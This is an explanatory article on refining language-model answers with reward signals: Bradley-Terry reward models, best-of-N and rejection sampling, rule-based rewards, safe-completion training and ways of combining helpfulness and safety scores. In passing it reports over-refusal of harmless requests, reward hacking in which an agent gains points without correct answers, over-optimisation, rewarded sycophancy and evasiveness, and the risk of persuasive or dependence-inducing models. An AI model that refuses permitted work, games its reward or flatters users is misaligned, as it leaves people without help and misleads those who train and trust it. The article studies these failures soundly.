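# Refining AI Answers with Reward Signals: Selecting and Rewriting for Style and Safety

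## What it means to refine answers with a reward signal

A large language model produces text by sampling, so asking it the same question twice usually yields two different answers, and often one is better. Developers can therefore have the model write several drafts, score each one, and send the user the draft with the highest score. They can also have a model rewrite a single draft and keep the new version only if its score is higher. The scores come from a *reward model*, which is trained on the judgements of people called *raters* to estimate how well people would like an answer to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the model that writes the drafts is the *policy*, a probability distribution over all the answers it might give.

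Selecting and rewriting can both happen while a user waits. The extra drafts then take computing time, the user sees only the selected draft, and the policy does not change. Developers also do both offline to make training data, and the selected text becomes an example for the policy to imitate.

No established term covers every way of refining answers with a reward signal. A phrase like "reward-preferred response refinement" is only a description, though the literature does name the parts. *Best-of-N sampling* means sampling N drafts and returning the one with the highest score. Usage of *rejection sampling* varies. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reserves it for the version that goes on to train the policy on the winners, while in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use "best-of-N rejection sampling"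 for selection with no training afterwards. Rewriting is called *self-refinement* when a model revises its own draft, and *feedback-and-edit* or *correction models* when developers train separate models for the job.

### From a rater's pick to a number

A reward model learns from *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater picks the second answer. The pair records only that choice, not the reason for it, which might have been the correct name, the full sentence or the note of caution. Separating those explanations takes many other pairs, and sometimes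 even those aren't enough.

People compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one out of ten partly because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. This matters most for qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness, where there is no single correct answer to copy.

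To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a rater's pick. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score s, that share becomes the logistic function of the score difference:

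P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

During training, the loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual pick. Some values:

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scored answer wins | Loss if the rater picks it | Loss if the rater picks the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
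| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. The size of the correction to the score gap is one minus the probability assigned to the rater's pick, so at a gap of 2 it is 0.12 for a correctly predicted pair and 0.88 for a wrongly predicted one.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 1 and 3 give the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 6 and 8. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 20 from every score for another would not change any prediction. Preference pairs therefore don't determine the level of the scores for any prompt. Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so an 8 for a poem and a 3 for an answer about tax do not mean that the poem is the better piece of work.

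Developers do normalise scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. But that sets one constant for the whole dataset and leaves each prompt's own level arbitrary. In *Lecture 2*, part of a course built on the textbook, Lambert gives an example of how this can matter. He scores four answers to each of five prompts and keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall. The third prompt gets two places (0.9 and 0.7) and the fifth gets none, because its best answer scored 0.6. He warns that choosing this way can favour easy prompts. The selection is also arbitrary, because adding 0.5 to every score for the fifth prompt would move its best answer to the top of the whole table without contradicting any preference pair.

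The Bradley-Terry rule makes a fairly strong assumption about raters. If answer A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C. So if raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the rule requires them to pick A over C 88% of the time. Real raters may not be that consistent, and Lambert calls the rule "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The score gap also measures how reliably raters would pick one answer over the other, which is different from how much better that answer is. For example, a misspelt word that everyone notices can produce a wide gap, while a dangerous error that most raters miss may produce hardly any.

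### Where the method comes from

The early work ran from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are small or weak by current standards. Lambert traces the modern form of the idea to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language, starting with style, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Raters read the opening of a book passage and chose which of four continuations was most "positive and happy" or, in a separate task, most "vividly descriptive". After the model was trained on about 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Summarising worked less well, because even after 60,000 labels the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news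 articles.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries a year later with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters, and released a set of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points. They also used best-of-N to quickly compare reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, and reported an early case of over-optimisation, in which a score keeps rising while the summaries get worse.

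In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced rewriting to this line of work. They had a model criticise its own answer to a harmful request against a written principle, rewrite the answer in response, and repeat. They then trained a model on the final rewrites, without using a score to decide which ones to keep. They used a reward model only in a later, separate stage. It learned from an AI system's comparisons of answers for harmlessness and people's comparisons for helpfulness, and its scores were used for reinforcement learning. Keeping a rewrite only when it scores higher combines the rewriting from the first stage with the reward model from the second.

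### How refinement differs from reinforcement learning

All three projects used reinforcement learning, which updates the policy directly from the score. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Without a constraint, this training can move the policy far from sensible text, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty was β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the original model. Averaged over the policy's answers, this logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

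The best possible policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(s/β), then rescales so that the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. With β set to 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has its odds against that answer multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing here either, because the rescaling cancels it.

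Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, but each answer takes roughly N times the computing of a single draft. Reinforcement learning requires computing up front to train the model, which then needs only one draft per answer. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for that training on their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

Training on selected answers, or *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, changes the model's weights, so people sometimes classify it as reinforcement learning. But developers use the score only to choose which drafts enter the training set, and the policy then learns to imitate those drafts as it would any other text. Each selected draft counts equally, no matter how narrowly it won. Rejected drafts have no effect on training, whereas reinforcement learning lowers the probability of bad answers. Lambert writes that rejection sampling can be used before or after reinforcement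 learning, and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. He adds that techniques related to best-of-N often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

### Score, choice, considered choice and welfare

A draft that scores higher can still be worse for the person who asked. The score can differ from the choice a rater would make between two answers, that choice can differ from the one the same rater would make with more time or knowledge, and even the better-informed choice can differ from what is good for the user. Suppose someone with a fever and a stiff neck asks whether it can wait until Monday. One draft is long, warm and reassuring, and the other bluntly advises seeing a doctor today. A rater with no medical training might well pick the reassuring draft, but would switch if told that those symptoms can mean meningitis.

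The gap between the reward model's scores and people's choices is the easiest to measure, because people can judge the same texts. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model rewarded length more than people did. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

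The copying summariser is the best early example of a gap between raters' choices and their considered choices. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. They also preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind, and suspected that some were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. That shortcut was reasonable, since the researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from the model trained by imitation. The evidence for a gap is indirect because it uses the researchers' own opinion in place of the raters' considered choices, and the same raters were not given more time to decide.

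Bai and colleagues report that raters in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. It's hard to know whether those raters chose hastily or actually preferred evasion. For the later comparisons, the researchers told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Raters' choices therefore depend partly on their instructions, and so does a reward model trained on those choices.

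Welfare is the furthest from anything in the data. A preference pair holds only a prompt, two answers and a pick, so someone would have to follow up with the user to learn whether the person with the stiff neck went to the doctor. The rater is usually not the person who will act on the answer, and even a user who knows all the facts can prefer something that does them no good. Stiennon and colleagues warned that people could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive or to make its users dependent on it. A dependent user may sincerely rate such a model highly. Lambert describes the general difficulty as the problem of getting an "ought" from an "is".

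## Building a score for style and safety

Developers have to decide what to ask raters before collecting any ratings, and gaps in the instructions can affect the score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI, where raters ranked answers to users who had asked about self-harm. Some raters favoured answers with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help someone in Kenya. The researchers use this example to show that raters fall back on their own assumptions when instructions are too vague. Fixing such a mistake often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

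Sometimes the rating comes from a *judge model*, a language model prompted to grade answers. Its instructions can be broad or narrow. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues gave their judge general principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. Mu and colleagues object that this leaves the definition of harm to the model. In their experience, language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than when they rate an answer against a long set of rules. But narrow questions make more work for developers, who must think of one for every fault they care about and decide how much each should count.

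### Comparing answers or labelling them one at a time

Comparing answers works well for judging style because people's absolute scores are inconsistent. Most people can say which of two answers is warmer, though few could say how warm an answer needs to be.

Safety is different because developers often need to know whether an answer is acceptable at all. Suppose two drafts both explain how to break into someone's email account, one in more detail than the other. A rater asked to choose the safer draft will pick the vaguer one, and the preference pair will record it as the winner, with nothing to show that it is also unacceptable. More such pairs don't help much, because only differences between scores matter under the Bradley-Terry rule, so no particular score means "safe enough".

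Labels of "safe" or "unsafe" provide the missing cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A reward model trained on such labels usually outputs the probability that an answer is safe, so a score of 0.9 should mean roughly the same thing for a question about medicines as for one about fireworks. The labels are only as consistent as the standard behind them, so developers write the standard down. Companies call this document a safety policy, which is unrelated to the *policy* of reinforcement learning. Two raters who disagree can then look up the relevant passage, and developers who change a rule can work out which labels to redo.

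In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used both formats when they asked people to evaluate OpenAI's models. Reviewers compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, with ties allowed, and rated the safety of each answer separately from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The researchers did not show reviewers OpenAI's safety policy because they wanted an independent view of what people consider safe, but they acknowledge that this makes the ratings more subjective.

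The division isn't strict. Some style requirements are easy to write as rules, such as keeping refusals short and not lecturing. Safety also has degrees that a yes-or-no label doesn't capture. An answer that reveals one risky detail and an answer with full instructions for a weapon both count as unsafe.

### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely on maths, code and other problems whose answers a program can check. For general requests, it built two reward models, one trained on comparisons for helpfulness and the other on labels for safety (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

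The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs, which an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, generated and judged. DeepSeek prompted the judge to write its own answer first, use it to find mistakes in the two candidates, and then consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that mattered. The judge then chose one of five verdicts, ranging from A is significantly better to B is significantly better. Judge models can favour an answer because of its position, so DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with an average difference of more than 1. It also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers similar overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones.

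The resulting score reflects DeepSeek-V3's judgments of answer quality under that prompt. The prompt doesn't mention warmth or tact, so they count only if the judge happens to favor them. Dropping the close pairs probably made the data cleaner, but it also left the reward model with fewer close comparisons to learn from. That could matter for best-of-N, which often involves choosing between drafts that are all fairly good.

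For safety, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. It trained the safety reward model on these individual labels rather than on comparisons between answers. The model scores R1's whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful material could appear anywhere in it. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

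DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and scored answers with only that set's reward model, so it never had to combine the two scores or decide how much helpfulness to trade for safety. But many real questions belong in both sets. On a safety prompt, a curt refusal can earn as much as a careful answer that stays within the rules. On a helpfulness prompt, the reward model penalises a dangerous answer only to the extent that it learned to do so from its judge.

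### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues broke their safety rules into many yes-or-no questions and added the results to an ordinary helpfulness score. They covered four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and gave each kind of request an ideal response type. A *hard refusal*, used for requests such as one for malware, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a *soft refusal*, used when someone wants to harm themselves, the model acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to get help, but gives no methods. The model should comply with all other requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful sentence or writing a story in which a character dies by suicide.

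The researchers then wrote 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it contains judgemental language. For each response type, rules rank combinations of propositions. An ideal hard refusal apologises, states that the model can't help and adds nothing else. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that contains the forbidden material ranks last. The same proposition can count for or against an answer depending on the request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help belongs in an ideal soft refusal but is a fault in a hard one.

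A judge model checks each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's prompts. Average accuracy across the propositions was 94% for the largest judge model and 44% for the smallest, which is worse than random guessing.

The total score for an answer is

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

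Each φ is the probability of a proposition, or of an overall class such as "ideal", and each w is a weight. To fit the weights, the researchers generated four drafts for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The loss for each pair of drafts is

max(0, 1 + total of the worse draft − total of the better draft)

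The loss is zero once the better draft scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the better draft scores 2.0 and the worse draft scores 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and the fitting procedure changes the weights to widen the gap. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Fitting the weights matters because the helpfulness score has its own scale. If the weights are too small, a fluent set of bomb instructions can still score highest, and if they are too large, helpfulness barely affects the total. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the trained models refused more harmless requests than with fitted weights.

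Mu and colleagues used the total score for reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with one trained only on helpfulness data and another that also learned from human safety ratings. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The test had 283 prompts that the models should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

| Training data for the reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
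| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is closer to the lower one. The rise from 91.7 to 97.1 comes entirely from less *over-refusal*, or declining requests the model could have answered safely. The model trained on human safety ratings refused about 15% of harmless requests. In one example, it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Rule Based Rewards cut the refusal rate for harmless requests to 3% but allowed some unsafe answers.

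Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a needless refusal, and F1 weights the two equally. The model with no safety data even has a higher F1 score than the one with human safety ratings, probably because four-fifths of the prompts were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found that the helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, compared with 96% with Rule Based Rewards and almost 100% with human safety ratings.

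The over-refusal came from an imbalance in the human ratings. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings came with an example of a bad refusal, so the safety data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although the safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, an earlier model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The researchers reduced the problem by adding refusals from a list of about 50 as low-ranked answers to harmless prompts, and the figures in the table come from this corrected version. Rule Based Rewards don't depend on such a balance, because a rule can penalise any needless refusal directly.

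The rules also helped with judgemental tone. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the helpfulness-only model refused but offered to help with something that "doesn't threaten people's safety and lives". The model trained with Rule Based Rewards just apologised and said it couldn't help. In tests on smaller models, the rules raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style from 0% to 77%. Training on human safety ratings did better, at 94%, even though the automated check used the same propositions as the Rule Based Rewards, but it required far more human labels. Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where they suggest keeping human preferences for qualities that are hard to write down.

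### Safe-completion training

When a model must either answer or refuse a request, its decision can depend heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues demonstrate this with two prompts for the same figures on igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse unsafe requests, fully answered the prompt phrased as an engineering calculation. It refused the other, which began with a question about how to light the material.

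Their alternative, *safe-completion training*, scores the answer itself. The reward is

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully follows the written safety rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why the model won't do it and offering useful alternatives.

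A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might reach 0.5, and a complete but dangerous answer gets 0. In reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. It also offered to write a circuit template without numbers.

OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. For a controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied. GPT-5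 Thinking also outscored o3 on both measures (90% against 85% for safety, 56% against 32% for helpfulness), but those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The controlled test compared whole training recipes, including the examples the model first learned to imitate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

The models' remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled test, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a scale of 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with some safety education scores 2, so a good part of the gain could come from adding a few sentences to each refusal.

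### Rubrics and constitutions as the score

More recent work extends the idea of separate criteria well beyond refusals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a *rubric* as a set of criteria for grading answers to a given prompt, each covering a quality such as correctness, clarity or safety. The criteria are ordinary sentences, so an ambiguous one can produce an unreliable reward. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to agents, which are models that act through software tools. It uses yes-or-no criteria for the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness. Grading the intermediate steps makes sense because an agent can do damage before it writes its final answer.

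In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to build a score from the entire constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into 329 rubric items. Each item covers a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of that behaviour. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are therefore separate items, because on a single scale from soft to harsh the best answer would be somewhere in the middle.

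The researchers kept 89 items for their experiments. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each graded a set of drafts on those items and separately ranked the drafts using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights so that a weighted sum of the item scores reproduced the rankings. They used this sum to select the best draft for each prompt and trained the models to imitate the selected drafts.

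Anyone can read the weights in a score like this, and some turned out to be wrong. For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. This is one reason the researchers also tried fixing the sign of each weight in advance. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests by hand and retrained, all three models became more helpful and more harmful. Some conflict was built in, because the prompts came from cases where people had judged the more helpful answer to be less safe. In those cases, developers can use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and harm, but not to remove the conflict.

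### Turning several scores into one

The way developers combine scores can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A user missed yesterday's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. Draft A gives a confident, friendly answer but leaves out what it depends on, such as which drug the user takes. Draft B advises against taking two tablets without checking first, explains what the advice depends on and suggests asking a pharmacist. Draft C declines to give medical advice. One reward model scores helpfulness and style together (h), and another scores safety (s).

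| Draft | h | s | 0.7h + 0.3s | h × s | s at least 0.98? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, confident and incomplete | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.72** | 0.27 | No |
| B, conditional advice | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.705 | **0.57** | No |
| C, refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | **Yes** |

The weighted sum picks draft A, the product picks draft B, and a gate that requires a safety score of at least 0.98 leaves only draft C. DeepSeek's approach of using one score per prompt would pick A if someone had labeled the question as helpfulness and C if they had labeled it as safety, so it would not pick B in either case.

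A weighted sum lets helpfulness make up for lost safety at a fixed rate. Moving from B to A gains 0.3 in helpfulness, worth 0.21, and loses 0.65 in safety, worth 0.195, so A wins by 0.015. Lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.68, and raising the weight on safety to match, makes B win. But some drafts can't win under any weights. Suppose we replace B with a draft that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. It would have the highest product, 0.30. In a weighted sum, though, A beats it whenever helpfulness has more than 43% of the weight, and C beats it whenever helpfulness has less than 50%.

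Developers have run into trouble with rewards that add scores together. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward added points for correctness and grounding and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. The agent earned its grounding points whether or not its answer was correct. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) warns that a model can gain easy points, such as those for length, at the expense of factual consistency. To prevent this, it lets the scores for good behaviour multiply the reward only when scores on essentials like factual consistency are high enough. Adjusting the weights may not be enough. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), different weights changed when a secondary reward took over but not the final outcome of training.

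Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high score to make up for a low one, but doubling helpfulness still offsets halving safety. A draft with h = 1.0 and s = 0.6 would score 0.60 and beat B. Only a safety score of exactly 0 rules a draft out. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", which is stricter than their formula.

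Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained on preference pairs doesn't provide. Adding 10 to h for all three drafts would leave the order of the weighted sums unchanged but would give C the highest product, 10.10 to 10.07. Worse, if two drafts both have h = −2, one with a safety score of 0.3 gets −0.6 and one with a perfect safety score gets −2, so the less safe draft wins. Developers who want to multiply must first map helpfulness onto a range such as 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping can change the winner.

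With a gate, the result depends on the threshold and on how accurate the safety score is near it. Draft B misses the 0.98 threshold by 0.03, which could easily be noise. If the threshold were 0.9, B and C would both pass and B would win on helpfulness. Setting the threshold too high produces over-refusal even when a safe and useful draft is available. Developers can also combine methods, as in *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), which deals with models that process images. It applies a safety gate first, then scores the answers that pass with a weighted sum.

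Hard thresholds can cause instability in training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two ways of discouraging long answers during reinforcement learning, multiplying the reward by a length factor or applying a length penalty only above a reward threshold. The threshold versions had lower task rewards and produced answers that were too short. The experiment is about length, so it's only indirect evidence about safety gates. Choosing among finished drafts shouldn't cause the same instability, because it doesn't change the model.

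Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, compared several rules for combining scores in emotional-support chat, where a reply can identify someone's feelings correctly and still respond badly. They scored 1,829 drafts for 369 prompts on five qualities and selected the top quarter under each rule. They counted a draft as a critical failure if its support strategy or final reply scored in the bottom quarter. A plain average selected 11 critical failures, or 2.4% of the selected drafts. The geometric mean, the minimum of the five scores and the researchers' own rule, which multiplies by the strategy and reply scores, selected none.

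That result is weaker than it looks, because a rule that multiplies by the strategy and reply scores will avoid drafts that score badly on them. The researchers also ranked drafts from all the prompts together, while refinement has to choose among drafts for one prompt. Within individual prompts, the top-ranked draft was a critical failure 14.9% of the time with the average and 11.1% with their rule. Some prompts presumably had no good drafts, in which case no way of combining the scores would have helped.

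In the tablet example, the sum, the product and the gate all assume that draft C's safety score of 1.0 is correct. The refusal contains nothing harmful, so someone who labels only the text will call it safe. But the user still doesn't know what to do and may take both tablets. If the safety rules covered that risk, C might score 0.5, and the 0.98 gate would reject all three drafts.

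## Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. N is the only setting. Because no draft depends on another, a server with spare capacity can write them all at the same time. The user then waits about as long as the slowest draft takes, but the developer still pays for all N drafts.

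### How often the winner beats a single draft

If no two drafts have the same score, the draft chosen by best-of-N outscores a fresh draft from the same policy with probability N/(N + 1). The N drafts and the fresh one all come from the same policy, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest. The fresh draft is therefore the highest with probability 1/(N + 1). Otherwise, the highest draft is among the N, and best-of-N returns it.

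Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give this argument and prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate once ties are possible. For example, a policy might give only two answers, one right and one wrong, each half the time. With a large N, best-of-N almost always returns the right answer, but a fresh draft is also right half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate levels off at 75%.

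These are wins by the reward model's own score. A reward model that assigned random numbers would also score the winner of four drafts above a fresh draft 80% of the time, but raters would prefer that winner only half the time.

### How far selection moves the policy

When scores are continuous, choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts makes an answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user as it would be with a single draft, where u is the share of the policy's drafts that score below that answer. No answer becomes more than N times as likely. With N = 4, an answer at the very top becomes 4 times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile becomes 0.004 times as likely.

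The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. At N = 16 it gives 1.84 nats, so a winning answer is typically about 6 times as likely under best-of-16 as under the original policy (e^1.84 ≈ 6.3, a geometric mean). Developers want this number to be low because a score for style or safety doesn't measure most of what the policy already does well, and staying close to the original policy helps preserve those abilities.

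Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be very loose when the policy tends to repeat itself. The policy with two answers can at most go from giving the right answer half the time to always giving it, a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64. When Beirami's team asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already too high at around 20 drafts.

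As a rule of thumb, the formula is accurate when N times the winning answer's probability under the original policy is far below 1, and loose when it is far above 1. A few paragraphs of advice will almost never come out word for word the same twice. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is too high by less than 0.0005 nats at N = 16, so the bound is nearly exact for most questions of style.

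Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-N with the best possible policy under a KL penalty. In small worked examples, the two had almost the same win rate at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N is therefore hard to improve on if developers trust the score completely and only want to stay close to the original policy.

### Diminishing returns

The last two columns below assume that the scores of a prompt's drafts follow a normal distribution.

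| N | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh draft | KL bound (nats) | Expected score gain (standard deviations) | Gain per extra draft since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.01 |

The first three extra drafts add about one standard deviation, while the 48 between N = 16 and N = 64 add little more than half of one and quadruple the computation.

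Actual quality improves less than the score does, because the score is an imperfect measure of quality. If score and quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the quality gain is half the score gain, or 0.88 standard deviations at N = 16. This estimate assumes the correlation holds among the highest scores. It may not, in which case quality can fall as N grows.

Developers can get more out of the same average number of drafts by sampling until one reaches a set threshold. If a quarter of all drafts reach the threshold, this takes four drafts on average, and the result beats a fresh draft 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. This method also moves further from the original policy, with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats compared with 0.64. Delay is a bigger practical problem, because the policy has to write the drafts one after another and an unlucky user may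 wait a long time.

### When no draft is good enough

Selection can't return an answer that the policy never writes. If each draft has probability p of being acceptable, at least one of N drafts is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, that is 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64. For p = 0, it is zero for any N. In the tablet example, if the policy always tells the user to take two tablets, best-of-N will return the friendliest version of that advice.

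If every draft is bad, choosing the highest-scoring one still returns a bad draft without warning, because some draft always has the highest score. Scores learned from preference pairs are only relative, so they can't show whether the best of sixteen drafts is actually good.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose fixing this when collecting the ratings, by letting raters reject all the drafts they see. They borrow the method from economists' models of consumer choice, in which a shopper can walk away without buying. The chance that a rater picks draft i is

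e^(score of i) / (1 + the sum of e^(score) over all the drafts)

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting every draft, which has a fixed score of 0. If two drafts score 1 and −1, the model predicts that raters pick the better draft 67% of the time, pick the worse one 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. A positive score now means a rater would accept the draft more often than reject it. The standard can differ between prompts, so raters can be strict about a factual question and lenient about a poem.

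The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already let raters mark both answers as invalid, but according to Rho and Lee, its creators removed those cases when they cleaned the data.

Rho and Lee tested the idea on a very small scale, using a 270-million-parameter Gemma model to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier with random noise added replaced human raters. A continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely positive than not. With ordinary best-of-N, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. More drafts gave the reward model more chances to overrate one.

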